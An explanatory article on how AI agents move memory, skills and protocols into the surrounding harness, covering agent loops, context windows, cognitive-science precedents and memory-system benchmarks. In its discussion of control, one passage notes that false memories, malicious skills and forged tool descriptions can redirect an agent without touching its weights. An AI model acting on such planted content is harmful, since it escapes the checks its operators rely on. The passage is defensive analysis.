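# Externalised cognition in AI agents: moving memory, skills and protocols out of the model's weights

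## How an AI agent is built from a model and the software around it

An AI agent is a computer program that works through a task in many steps, such as changing software or researching a question on the web, with little human direction between steps. Most recent agents combine a large language model (LLM), which takes in text and produces more text, with ordinary software that prepares the model's input, acts on its output and keeps records. Engineers call this surrounding software the harness, or sometimes the scaffold. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook from Leiden University (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), describes an agentic LLM as an LLM plus a harness.

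An agent's memory of past work, its skills for doing a job and its protocols for dealing with other systems can sit in the model or in the harness, the software around it. Since about 2023, developers have put more of them in the harness. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) argues that this shift explains much of the recent progress in agents.

### Weights, tokens and training

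A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks, each with its own number in the model's vocabulary. Given a series of tokens, the model calculates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software picks one of the more likely tokens, adds it to the series and runs the model again, building the reply one token at a time.

The weights, or parameters, are the numbers inside the model that determine the result of this calculation. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, has 1.6 trillion weights and uses 49 billion of them for each token (DeepSeek-AI, 2026, *DeepSeek-V4*).

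Training sets the model's weights. Pretraining has the model repeatedly predict the next token in existing text, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. DeepSeek did this with 33 trillion tokens. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for fields such as mathematics, coding and agent work, first on good examples and then by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a high score. It then trained a single model to reproduce the specialists' output.

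After that, the weights stay fixed while people use the model. A different prompt (the text that goes into the model) changes the output but not the weights. Further training, called fine-tuning, does change them. A model therefore lacks reliable information about events after a certain date. For Claude Fable 5.1, which the American company Anthropic released on September 1, 2026, that date is June 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). Correcting even one fact in the weights, such as who leads a country, requires retraining the model or editing the weights directly, and Zhou and colleagues warn that either can damage other abilities.

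### The context window

Anything newer has to reach the model as text in the prompt, which has limited room. The context window is the number of tokens a model can take into account in one call, including both the prompt and the reply. Early models had room for about 2,000 tokens. All four models in Anthropic's *Models overview*, from the cheapest to the most capable, have a window of one million, as does DeepSeek-V4. Anthropic estimates that a million tokens is roughly 555,000 words with Claude's current vocabulary. The same number of tokens held about 750,000 words in Anthropic's older models, so windows of the same size can hold different amounts of text.

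A long prompt can also make the output worse. In its developer guide *Context windows*, Anthropic compares the window to working memory and warns that accuracy and recall decline as it fills, an effect engineers call context rot. Earlier research cited by Zhou and colleagues found that models were much less likely to retrieve information when it was in the middle of a long input.

The model keeps nothing from a call once it ends. Its weights are unchanged, and the text is lost unless something outside the model has stored a copy and sends it again. A chatbot seems to remember the start of a conversation because the software sends the whole conversation with every new message. Anthropic tells developers to do this in *Using the Messages API*. It also lets them insert earlier "replies" that Claude never produced, and Claude has no record of its own to check them against.

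Some services store the conversation for the developer. With a feature that Anthropic offers in beta, a developer sends only the new message, and the server adds the earlier ones if the last request was no more than five minutes ago. The conversation is then stored on Anthropic's servers instead of the developer's, and the model's weights do not change.

### Tool calls and the agent loop

A model outputs text, so it cannot open a file or run a program itself. Tool calls let the harness do these things for it. The harness puts a list of tools into the prompt, each with a name, a description and a format for its inputs. When the model outputs a request in that format, such as one to list the files in a folder, the harness carries it out and adds the result to the text. As Anthropic's *How tool use works* puts it, "The model never runs anything on its own." The model receives a tool's description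 and result, but not the code behind it. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats a tool call as a proposal, which the harness can check, refuse or repair before anything happens.

The agent loop repeats this exchange. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the prompt to the model, which returns either a tool call or a message for the user. If the model returns a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the call and its result to the prompt, and sends the prompt to the model again. A message for the user ends the turn.

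Codex sends the full history with every call to the model. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, Codex sends 1,000 + 2,000 + … + 10,000 = 55,000 tokens in total over ten steps, and about five million over a hundred. Providers reduce the computation by reusing saved calculations for the part of the prompt that has not changed. But one turn can include hundreds of tool calls, so the harness still has to shorten the history before it overflows the context window.

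The core of a harness can be quite small. Grootendorst (2026), in *A Visual Guide to Agent Harnesses*, presents a teaching example of around 600 lines of code, which makes an agent out of Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google. Harnesses for daily use do far more. Guo and colleagues sort their work into six jobs:

- turning events in the outside world into text for the model
- choosing what goes into the context
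- running the loop
- carrying out actions
- storing files and the state of the task
- checking and restricting what the agent does

Developers make these choices very differently. Grootendorst says that one model in four open-source harnesses makes "four completely different agents". For example, Pi is deliberately minimal, while OpenClaw works as a personal assistant with more than 30 chat channels. This comparison covers features and doesn't measure how much the same model's performance varies between harnesses.

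### One request, step by step

In an example from Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, someone asks a coding agent to add a like button to every post on a website, run the tests and open a pull request (a proposed set of changes for the project's maintainers to review and accept).

The harness starts by building a prompt around the request. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, adds general instructions, information about the tools and a file of conventions written by the project's developers. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, it also loads up to 200 lines of notes it saved in earlier sessions. The harness assembles all of this context before the model's weights are used.

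The first call returns a request to search the project for the code that displays posts. The weights supply the habit of searching before editing and a general idea of how websites are organised. For common operations such as editing files, they also supply familiarity with the request format, because Anthropic trained Claude on thousands of successful runs with those exact formats. The context supplies the goal and the fact that a search tool is available. The harness runs the search and appends the results.

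A few calls later, the relevant files are in the context, and the model outputs an edit. The edit relies on the weights for the programming language and on the files for the names this project uses for its buttons and database fields. Before the harness writes the new version to disk, it checks the user's permission settings and saves a copy of the old file so the user can undo the change.

Next the model outputs a command to run the tests, small programs that check whether the software behaves as it should. The harness runs them, and suppose one fails because the site now counts a second click by the same person as a second like. The harness adds the error message to the context. From its weights alone, the model could have produced only a guess about whether the code worked. With the error message as well, it can produce a likely cause and a correction on the next call. The harness applies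 the correction and reruns the tests, which pass.

The model then outputs the commands that record the change and open the pull request, along with a description of what it has done. Some of the wording may come from the harness, since Claude Code puts its own instructions about pull requests into the context unless the user switches them off. Claude Code's saved copies can restore files on the user's machine but cannot reverse an action on a remote system, so here the user has to rely on the permission settings. The loop ends when the model produces a message without a tool call, though a person still has to check the button.

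If the user returns the next morning and asks for a counter beside the button, a new session opens without yesterday's conversation, and the model's weights hold no record of the work. Claude Code has saved the conversation to a file on the user's disk and can load it again. If the conversation is not loaded, the agent has to find out about the button from the code or a saved note.

### Benchmarks and pass rates

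Developers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed method of marking. An agent's pass rate is the share of those tasks it solves. *Agentic coding without the cloud* (2026), for instance, gave an agent a series of data-preparation tasks and compared each dataset it produced with the known correct one. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark for coding agents, consists of real problem reports from software projects and uses tests to decide whether the agent's change fixes the problem. Exam-style benchmarks such as MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions, are simpler because the model answers each question once and its answer has no effect on what comes next.

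These figures depend partly on chance. The software picks tokens partly at random, so an agent may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. *Agentic coding without the cloud* ran every task three times. It kept the randomness fairly high because, with less, the agent often stayed stuck on the first bugs in its own code. Small changes to a prompt, "a comma here or there", can also decide whether a method works, and van Duijn and colleagues tell their students to always do several runs.

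If an agent has a 60% chance of solving each of 100 tasks, the standard deviation of its pass rate from run to run is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or about 4.9 percentage points. A three-point lead on a single run would therefore be weak evidence that one agent is better than another. The spread is narrower when an agent reliably solves some of the tasks and reliably fails others.

An agent's pass rate depends on both its model and its harness. To measure what one contributes, researchers have to change it and hold the other fixed.

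### From larger models to lasting infrastructure

For some years developers sought better results mainly by improving the model. Zhou and colleagues divide the history into three overlapping stages, and in the earliest, progress meant larger models and more training. Researchers had found that a model's prediction error falls in a regular way as parameters, training text and computing power increase. Scaling up still works, but each gain takes more computing power. Guo and colleagues cite Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024. Training the version with 405 billion parameters took 30.8 million hours of processor time, compared with 7.0 million for the version with 70 billion, and it scored 2.6 points higher on the MMLU test. The gain was probably small partly because strong models already scored so high on the test that they had little room to improve.

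Meanwhile, other researchers left the weights alone and worked on the prompt. In few-shot prompting, which became popular with the models of 2020, the user includes a handful of solved examples and the model continues the pattern. In retrieval-augmented generation, from the same year, a program searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the prompt. If the search finds the right passage, the model doesn't need to have the answer in its weights.

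ReAct, a method from 2022, added actions to the prompt by having the model alternate between written reasoning and requests such as a Wikipedia lookup. The result of each request goes into the text before the model continues reasoning. Van Duijn and colleagues report that ReAct's success rate was higher than that of systems trained by imitation or reinforcement learning, by 34 percentage points on ALFWorld, which simulates household tasks, and by 10 on WebShop, which simulates online shopping. Today's agent products use much the same loop.

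However, context disappears when a session ends, and in 2023 developers began to build structures that last longer. Auto-GPT and BabyAGI, two open-source projects, put a model in a loop with a task list, a stored memory and access to the web. Both are now of historical interest, mainly because they showed that even a crude harness could keep a model working for longer than a single prompt could. In 2024, the research system SWE-agent provided experimental evidence that the harness affects performance. According to Guo and colleagues, its designers substantially improved its results on SWE-bench by redesigning the commands and displays through which the model worked on a code repository, without changing the model itself.

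Such experiments have become standard features of current coding agents. OpenAI's command-line Codex, launched in April 2025, and Claude Code both now support project instructions, permission rules and connections to outside services. In Claude Code, these persist when a session ends or the user switches models.

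## What it means to externalise cognition

People do much of their thinking with external aids such as notes, diagrams and calculators. Cognitive scientists studied these aids long before language-model agents existed, and Zhou and colleagues draw on that research for their central idea that an external aid helps mainly by changing the user's task.

### Cognitive artefacts

In 1991 the psychologist Donald Norman introduced the term "cognitive artefact" for an artificial device that maintains, displays or operates on information. Without a shopping list, for example, a shopper has to recall each item from memory without a prompt, whereas a shopper with a list can read "rice" and look for it on the shelves. Zhou and colleagues, drawing on Norman, describe this as turning a recall problem into a recognition problem. The list does not increase the capacity of the shopper's memory. In *Cognitive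 Artifacts* (1999), the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins makes the same point that someone who writes something down and reads it later does the familiar job of remembering with a different set of skills.

The form of an artefact can greatly affect how hard a task is. Norman, in *Things that make us smart* (1993), illustrates this with a game in which two players take turns choosing digits from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. Suppose player A has 8, 4 and 5, player B has 2 and 3, and it is B's turn. Most people need some arithmetic to find the right move. If the digits are arranged in a square with the rows 4-9-2, 3-5-7 and 8-1-6, every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15. The game is then equivalent to noughts and crosses, and B can see at a glance that they must take the 6 in the corner to block A's diagonal.

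A computer program, however, has less to calculate in the arithmetic version. Norman concludes that the best form depends on who or what is using it. So the notes that work best for an agent's model may not be the easiest for a person to check.

An artefact can also move a difficulty instead of removing it. Norman describes a study of pill organisers, boxes with compartments for different times of day. They should make it easy to take the right pills at lunchtime, but someone first has to interpret the prescriptions and fill the compartments. One patient put in twice the recommended dose, and one type of box took an average of more than nine minutes to fill. An agent's saved notes carry a similar risk, because an error made while writing a note will affect every later session that relies on it.

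### Cues and constraints

People also arrange ordinary objects to make thinking easier. *The Intelligent Use of Space* (Kirsh, 1995) describes a cook who wanted to spread sliced vegetables evenly around a platter without running out of tomatoes halfway. She laid out the slices of each vegetable in a row. People judge length more reliably than area or volume, so she could see how much of each was left without counting.

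For *Complementary Strategies*, Kirsh asked five people to add up the coins in a series of pictures. They took 22.5 seconds on average and got 68% of the sums wrong when they had to keep their hands still, compared with 18.7 seconds and 42% when they could point and count on their fingers. Five people are too few for a precise estimate of the benefit. Kirsh also notes that arranging things takes time and effort, so it helps only when it saves more than it takes.

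Kirsh's distinction between cues and constraints is especially useful for agents. A large supermarket display is a cue because it draws shoppers' attention to a product but leaves them free to buy another. A wedge under a door is a constraint because it physically stops the door from moving. A project instruction file that tells a coding agent to run the tests before opening a pull request is a cue, since the model can still output the command to open one without testing. A harness that refuses that command until the tests pass imposes a constraint. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) makes the same distinction, classing lasting instructions as text that the model receives and saying that a mandatory check needs a control outside the model's discretion.

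### Distributed cognition and the extended mind

In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), Hutchins studied thinking in whole groups of people and their instruments, an approach called distributed cognition. He also applied it to an airliner cockpit. Before landing, the crew looks up the right speeds for the aircraft's weight on a printed card and sets small markers around the airspeed dial. During the approach, the pilots compare the needle with the markers, so they don't have to remember the numbers. A study of the pilots' memories alone would miss most of how the crew keeps track of the speeds.

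Some of these aids originally had a different purpose. In his encyclopedia entry, Hutchins mentions bartenders who use the shapes and positions of glasses on the bar to keep track of a large order. Similarly, a coding agent can learn what an earlier session did by reading the program that session changed, even though nobody wrote the program to serve as the agent's memory.

In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argue that objects outside the body can be part of a person's mind. Their example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes whatever he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he looks up the address. Another visitor, Inga, remembers it. Otto always carries the notebook, consults it easily and trusts what he finds there, so Clark and Chalmers argue that it does for him what Inga's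 memory does for her. They conclude that the notebook is part of Otto's mind, and that he believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked up the address.

The philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa object that something can be coupled to a mind without being part of it. In an air conditioner, they point out, liquid evaporates inside a coil, but the evaporation does not extend to the compressor and ducts connected to it. They also argue that thoughts have meaning in their own right, while marks in a notebook have meaning only because people treat them as symbols. Clark has replied that what matters is the part the notebook plays in the larger system it forms with Otto, and that nobody claims the notebook thinks by itself.

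Developers can use the idea of externalisation without settling this dispute. Suppose an agent solves 50 of 100 tasks without a file of notes and, over many runs, reliably solves 60 with it. The file has improved the agent's performance, whether or not it is part of a mind and whether or not a language model has one. Adams and Aizawa's objection is compatible with this result, since they accept that external objects can influence thinking.

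Zhou and colleagues treat externalisation as a design principle, to be judged by how reliable an agent is, how well its parts combine and how easily people can govern it. They decline to commit to the "stronger ontological claims" of the extended mind thesis. Later in their review they describe intelligence as distributed across the weights, memory stores, skills and monitoring systems, which comes close to the stronger view. But their practical argument requires only the weaker claim that an agent's performance depends on all of these.

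The practical argument doesn't need a theory of mind. It can rest on what Floridi and his co-authors, in earlier work, call enveloping, where engineers reshape the environment so that a machine of limited intelligence can succeed in it. A dishwasher, for example, doesn't need to recognise a plate or find its way around a kitchen, because its makers enclosed a simple mechanism in a box with racks that hold the plates in place. Gertler and colleagues describe the harness as a digital envelope for a model.

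The comparison with people has limits. According to Hutchins, people's skills may fade when an artefact takes over the work. A model's weights stay fixed during use, so having a calculator does not make its arithmetic worse. Hutchins also points out that an artefact is useful only to someone who knows how to use it. People can learn how through practice, but a model has to get this knowledge from training or instructions in the prompt.

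### The definition and its three pairings

Zhou and colleagues define externalisation as gradually moving "cognitive burdens" from the model to structures outside it, which must be "persistent, inspectable, and reusable". They identify three kinds of burden and pair each with a change in the model's task.

**Memory turns recall into retrieval.** The coding agent that added a like button yesterday now has to add a counter. A saved note records which database table holds the likes. The harness finds the note and puts it into the prompt, so the model only has to apply it. Zhou and colleagues compare this to the shopping list, a comparison that fits general facts better than past sessions. A model may be able to produce a well-known fact from its weights, if unreliably, but it cannot recall yesterday's session without the note.

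The pairing also combines the work of the harness, which searches for a note, and the model, which uses whatever the search returns. Zhou and colleagues therefore argue that good retrieval matters more than a large store. If the search misses the right note, the agent behaves as if it had never saved it.

A model that works out a long procedure from scratch each time may skip a step, change the order or stop too early. A skill supplies the procedure in writing, along with rules of thumb for difficult choices and limits on what is acceptable. The model can then select, combine and adapt prepared procedures to suit the case instead of improvising. Zhou and colleagues distinguish tools, which perform operations such as running a test, from skills, which explain how to use such operations to complete a type of job.

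Protocols replace ad hoc exchanges between a model and other systems with contracts, which are formats that both sides have agreed on in advance. A contract specifies what a request must contain, which steps may follow and who has permission to do what. The model fills in named fields instead of guessing what the other system will accept, but it still has to produce the right request at the right time.

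Programmers, not the model, did some of the work that protocols remove. Zhou and colleagues note that without a shared format, each new tool needs its own integration code, which programmers write. A protocol such as MCP, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, therefore partly replaces one external structure with another.

In their account, the harness is the environment in which memory, skills and protocols run, and it sets how much of the limited context window each gets. They do not count it as a fourth kind of externalisation.

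### Testing the definition on hard cases

The definition uses terms that Zhou and colleagues do not explain. On a reasonable reading, a structure is persistent if it survives the end of a session, inspectable if a person can examine it and work out what it contributes, and reusable if it can be used again in other runs or tasks. The structure must also be outside the weights. The table applies these tests to six difficult cases.

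| Case | Outside the weights? | Persistent? | Inspectable? | Reusable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | Yes | Only if saved | Text is readable | Only if saved |
| Very long context | Yes | Only if saved | Yes, but slow to read | Only if saved |
| Vector database without the original text | Yes | Yes | Hardly | Yes |
| Small set of weights loaded on demand | Only until loaded | Yes | Hardly | Yes, with the right model |
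| Sub-agent that is another model | Outside the first model's | Yes | Messages only | Yes |
| Calculator | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the code is open | Yes |

A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. Each step becomes part of the text the model uses for the next, like the intermediate sums a person jots down during a long addition. Kirsh counts those jottings as a way of using the environment to think, even if they are useful for only a few seconds. Zhou and colleagues' definition is narrower than the research behind it, and would exclude a chain of thought because the procedure exists only during the current run. If the harness saves the model's plan to a file and loads it again the next day, the plan does qualify. A person can read a chain of thought, but it may not accurately reflect the calculation that produced the answer.

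A context window of a million tokens can hold a whole project's documents, but its contents disappear after the call. The persistent structure is the file or database from which the harness fills the window. Zhou and colleagues call context ephemeral but also list it among the places into which knowledge has moved out of the weights, which is not entirely consistent. Taken strictly, their definition covers the saved documents but not the prompt made from them.

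A vector database represents each passage as a long list of numbers, and passages with similar meanings have similar lists. Most also keep the original text, so a person can read the records even if it is hard to say why the search chose a particular one. If a database keeps only the numbers, it is still persistent and reusable, but a person can learn almost nothing by reading it. An operator could still delete a record and see whether the agent's behaviour changes. Zhou and colleagues' survey of external memory includes ENGRAM, which they say compresses memory into latent state representations. Their category of memory is therefore wider than their definition, which requires structures that people can inspect.

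Small sets of weights create a similar problem. A common technique, low-rank adaptation, leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. If a layer of the model uses a matrix *W* of 4,096 × 4,096 numbers, it has about 16.8 million weights. The technique adds the product of two smaller matrices, *B* with 4,096 × 8 numbers and *A* with 8 × 4,096, so the layer calculates with *W* + *BA*. Together, *B* and *A* have 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many as *W*. A developer can keep them in a separate file and load it for one type of task, as an agent does with a skill. But a person can't tell what procedure the file contains by reading it, and once loaded it works as part of the weights.

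An agent can also pass part of a job to a sub-agent. If the sub-agent runs on another model, the work moves from one set of weights to another. The request and reply may be in a clear format that the harness logs, but the ability to do the work is as hard to inspect as before. If the sub-agent uses a fresh copy of the same model, the ability hasn't moved, and the harness has only divided the work between two context windows. In both cases the exchange is external in Zhou and colleagues' sense, but the expertise is still in a model's weights.

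The calculator fits the definition best. To multiply 306 by 238, the model outputs a request, and an ordinary program returns 72,828. The program persists, any agent can use it, and an engineer can examine its code or check its results. Yet it does not fit well into any of the three pairings, because it performs a calculation rather than storing the agent's past, explaining how to do a job or setting a format for communication. Zhou and colleagues treat such tools as the operations that skills and protocols use, so their three categories leave out calculation, one of the oldest reasons for giving work to a machine.

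The border between model and harness is also blurred. Gertler and colleagues exclude the model's weights and the project being worked on from the harness, but acknowledge that this boundary is "not always sharp", partly because companies train models for use with particular harnesses. A skill file may work well only because training has taught the model to follow such files. Comparing the same agent with and without the file would measure what the file adds for that model, but would not show that the ability is entirely in the file.

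### Three claims in one thesis

Zhou and colleagues combine three claims about agents:

- Developers have moved much of their design effort from the model to the structures around it.
- Much of the recent progress in agents comes from this move.
- The resulting agents are easier to audit and control.

Any of these could be true without the others. Developers could spend most of their time on harnesses while better models produced most of the gains. An unreadable vector database could raise an agent's pass rate while making its behaviour harder to explain. A complete log of an agent's actions could help an auditor without helping the agent solve more tasks.

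In their review, Zhou and colleagues build their argument by gathering published systems and earlier surveys into one framework. They ran no experiments of their own, and they acknowledge that their account of skills as cognitive artefacts is "primarily theoretical rather than directly empirical".

This method is best for showing where design effort has gone. The review traces research themes from prompting to memory, skills, protocols and harnesses between 2022 and 2026, and finds that Codex and Claude Code now have similar controls, logs and permission systems. Gertler and colleagues describe an OpenAI team that built a product of around a million lines of code without writing any by hand. The team's early progress was slow because the agent's environment lacked the tools and structure it needed. This evidence supports the claim that harnesses have become a major part of the work, but it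 does not show that developers now put less into models. Companies such as DeepSeek still train theirs on tens of trillions of tokens.

Zhou and colleagues also expect some abilities to move back into the model as models improve. Because their account allows movement in both directions, it could explain almost any outcome unless it specifies which abilities should move. They give some guidance, saying that frequently changing knowledge, procedures that many agents reuse and rules that people need to inspect belong outside the model, while stable, general abilities that have to work quickly belong in the weights. Researchers could test these expectations against what developers build.

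Zhou and colleagues write that many of the largest gains in reliability came without any change to the model, but this claim needs stronger evidence than the three broad surveys and the conceptual framework they cite. They also say that current benchmarks cannot separate the harness's contribution from the model's, because both appear in the same pass rate. They infer that researchers underestimate the harness, but the same problem prevents them from showing that it produced those gains. They recommend removing parts of a harness one at a time and trying the same harness with different models.

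Even a successful test of that kind would not show how much of the improvement since 2023 came from models and how much from harnesses, because both have changed and the test is made at one point in time. Gertler and colleagues report comparisons in which the same model scored several times higher in one harness than in another. These are good evidence that harnesses matter, but they have the same limit.

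If only inspectable structures count as externalised, the claim about auditing and control is partly true by definition. In practice, auditing and control depend on whether the structures developers build are inspectable, and whether an outsider can use them to establish what an agent did and why. A readable skill file shows which instructions the agent had available, but an auditor also needs a record of the agent's actions to check whether the model followed them.

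Zhou and colleagues argue that training can only make unwanted behaviour less likely, while an external rule can block an action every time. This advantage applies to constraints, which the harness enforces, provided that the rule covers the action and the agent has no other route. An instruction in a memory note or a skill file is only a cue and cannot block an action. Zhou and colleagues also warn that external structures give attackers new targets, because false memories, malicious skills and forged tool descriptions can all change what an agent does without changing its weights.

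## Memory: keeping an agent's state outside the model

To add a counter beside the like button it built yesterday, the coding agent may need records from that session. A memory store keeps them in files or a database, and the harness copies some of them into later prompts. Choosing what to keep and finding the right record months later are harder than storing the records, and elaborate systems often do no better at these tasks than very simple ones.

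### What an agent's memory contains

Zhou and colleagues sort memories into four kinds. The first is the working state of a task, which includes the plan, the open files and the current guess about a bug. It goes out of date quickly, but an agent that loses it halfway through a job has to reconstruct it. The second is records of particular events in past runs, such as yesterday's failed test, in which a second click counted as a second like. The third is general knowledge that applies to every run, such as the project's limit of one like per person. The fourth is facts about a user or team, such as a developer's preference for short descriptions. Zhou and colleagues would store these facts separately because they need their own privacy and retention rules.

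The contents of a context window disappear after each call, so even a long context window is not a memory. In the crudest form of memory, the harness saves every transcript and loads them all into each new prompt. In *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions*, Hu, Wang and McAuley (2025) use "memory" only for a compressed and distilled version of the past. That definition seems too narrow, since some of the most accurate systems in later tests search the raw transcripts.

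Memory differs from a skill. "Three test runs failed because the database was off" is a memory because it records what happened. "Start the database, then run the tests" is a skill if it is in a file that the agent loads for every testing job. According to Zhou and colleagues, memory becomes skill when a pattern in the records is turned into an explicit, reusable procedure.

### From an event to the prompt

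Suppose a developer has the agent move a site's likes from a database table called "votes" to one called "reactions". A later session can use this fact only if several steps go right. *Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?* (2026), which compares 12 systems, groups these steps into storage, extraction, retrieval and maintenance.

The harness first has to store information from the session, either by saving the whole transcript or by having a model extract the facts that seem worth keeping, such as "Likes are in the reactions table." Extracted notes are short, so loading them uses few tokens. But the model has to predict what later sessions will need, and whatever it leaves out is lost unless the harness also keeps the transcript.

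The agent then has to find the note. Grep, a command-line tool, searches files directly for lines containing a given word or pattern, so it needs no index. BM25, a formula for keyword search, ranks passages by how often they contain the words of the query and gives rare words more weight. Vector search represents the meanings of the query and the passages as lists of numbers and compares them, so a search for "thumbs up" could find a note about likes. Some systems also build a graph, in which labelled links connect items such as "likes" and "reactions table".

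When the request for a counter arrives, many harnesses search the notes once, using the request as the query, before they call the model. Others give the model a search tool, so it can try different words if the first results don't contain the answer. Either way, the notes enter the prompt as ordinary text. They are cues in Kirsh's sense, and the model can still output an edit that contradicts them.

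Maintenance continues as long as the store exists. The harness, or a background model, merges duplicate notes, replaces outdated values and deletes notes that are no longer needed. If it misses the old note about the votes table, the store contains two contradictory notes, and the search has to rank one above the other.

### How the wrong note can win

A much-copied way of ranking notes comes from *Generative Agents* (2023), which used GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model of the time, to run the characters in a simulated village. Each character had a memory stream, a dated list of everything it had observed. For a given query, the program gave every record a score:

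score = recency + importance + relevance

Recency is 0.995^*h*, where *h* is the number of in-game hours since the program last retrieved the record. For importance, the model rates each new record from 1 to 10. Cleaning a room got a 2, and asking someone out on a date got an 8. Relevance is the cosine similarity between the record's list of numbers and the query's, which is close to 1 when the two lists point in nearly the same direction. The program rescales each quantity so that the lowest value among the records becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. It then adds the three, ranks the records by their totals, and fills the prompt from the top. The formula allows for different weights, but the researchers set them all to 1.

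The table applies this formula to the coding agent. The query is the request for a like counter, and the values for the three notes are invented.

| Note | Hours since last retrieved | Recency | Importance | Similarity | Score after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Likes are in the reactions table" (correct) | 200 | 0.367 | 4 | 0.82 | 0 + 0 + 1 = 1.00 |
| "Likes are in the votes table" (outdated) | 10 | 0.951 | 4 | 0.80 | 1 + 0 + 0.96 = 1.96 |
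| "A failed database update took the site offline" | 100 | 0.606 | 9 | 0.30 | 0.41 + 1 + 0 = 1.41 |

The outdated note ranks first and the correct one last. If the prompt has room for only two notes, the model never receives the right table name. Similarity alone would have ranked the correct note first, but by a small margin. Giving relevance more weight barely helps, because both notes about likes are almost equally relevant. The weight would have to exceed 26 before the correct one ranked above the other.

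The error arises because the program measures recency by when it last retrieved a note, so an old note that the agent used this morning counts as fresh. Each retrieval also makes the note count as recent again, so it is more likely to be retrieved the next time. Rescaling over only three notes exaggerates small differences, but the same error can happen in a store of thousands. Recording when each fact became true, or overwriting the old note, would address the cause.

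*Generative Agents* also had the model write "reflections", general conclusions drawn from many records. Whenever the importance ratings of new events added up to 150, the model wrote three questions about the latest 100 records. The program retrieved records for each question, and the model wrote conclusions that cited their evidence. Without reflections, a character named Klaus chose to spend an hour with the neighbour he ran into most often, though they had never talked in depth. With them, he chose a woman who shared his interest in research.

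*Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) reports that most retrieval-based memory systems still use the village's scoring method.

### Paging, managed facts and plain files

*MemGPT* (2023) borrowed the idea of paging from operating systems. A computer has a small, fast main memory and a large, slow disk. When programs need more room than main memory offers, the operating system moves some data to the disk and fetches it back when needed. MemGPT treats the context window as main memory and external storage as the disk, and the model moves data between them through tool calls.

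*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes MemGPT's three tiers of memory. The context window holds the instructions, recent messages and records in use. One external store holds all past messages in searchable form, and another holds documents and long-term knowledge. The model has to search for a fact in either store before using it, and it may never do so if nothing in the context indicates that the fact exists. Developers can easily miss a bad decision about what to move into or out of the context window, because it produces only a slightly worse answer rather than the error message that a failed tool call produces.

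MemGPT later became the Letta platform, according to *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026). *Beyond Recall* (2026) tests Letta alongside three other commercial systems, Mem0, Supermemory and Zep, and finds that they have converged on much the same features, including vector search and a record of where each memory came from. Letta still differs in that it keeps blocks of text about the user and the model's own role in the context window, and the model rewrites them.

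Mem0, introduced in *Mem0* (2025), originally managed its store more actively. A model extracted facts from a conversation and compared each with the facts already stored. As *MemoryBench* (2025) explains, the model then added the fact, updated an old one, deleted an old one or did nothing. In the example of the likes, an update would have replaced "votes" with "reactions" and avoided the wrong ranking.

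In 2026 the company behind it, also called Mem0, abandoned updates and deletions after finding that overwriting sometimes erased key details and that deleted facts sometimes turned out to matter later. The new version only adds facts. It can therefore answer questions about earlier facts that have since changed, but it relies on the search and the model to work out which fact is current.

Coding agents in 2026 make heavy use of plain files. *Harness Engineering for Self-Improvement* (Weng, 2026) lists the file system as persistent memory among the basic design patterns for a harness. InfiAgent, a research system that Zhou and colleagues describe, goes further by making files the only authoritative record of the task. It writes its plan, intermediate results and tool outputs to them. Before each step, the model receives the last few actions and a snapshot of the files instead of the full history.

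Files that load in every session have to stay short. *Fragments* (2026), notes from a retreat for software developers, reports that one participant keeps the agent's instruction file under 200 lines because even a model with a large context window may focus on the wrong parts of it. *MemMachine* (2026) describes another current design, from the company Mastra, that avoids searching altogether. Two background agents condense the conversation into a dated log, and the whole log stays in the context window.

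### Memory systems against simple baselines

A memory system is worth using only if it outperforms two simpler methods, which are putting the whole history into the prompt and searching the saved text with ordinary tools. LongMemEval, a widely used benchmark, contains 500 questions about long chats between a user and an assistant. Its shorter histories are about 115,000 tokens each, so they fit easily into a current context window.

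*Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash on LongMemEval. The model answered 66.6% of the questions correctly with the whole history in the prompt, 65.6% with StateMem, the researchers' own memory system, and 59.4% with Mem0. Each figure comes from a single run, and the one-point gap between the whole history and StateMem could easily be chance.

Companies report much higher scores. Mem0 reports that its new algorithm scores 94.4% on LongMemEval, up from 67.8% for the old one. Mem0 tested its hosted service with a different model, so this result does not contradict the lower scores found elsewhere. But Mem0 compares the new algorithm with the old one, which doesn't show how well the same model would have done with the whole history. On BEAM, another benchmark of long conversations, the score Mem0 reports falls to 48.6% when the history reaches ten million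 tokens.

Hu and colleagues tested a wider range of abilities with MemoryAgentBench. They fed agents long texts piece by piece, then checked whether the agents could find details, learn from examples, understand a whole novel and replace old facts with new ones. GPT-4o-mini averaged 42.2% across the four abilities when given as much recent text as its context window could hold. With the same model, BM25 keyword search averaged 41.5%, MemGPT 28.3%, Zep 24.0% and Mem0 21.1%.

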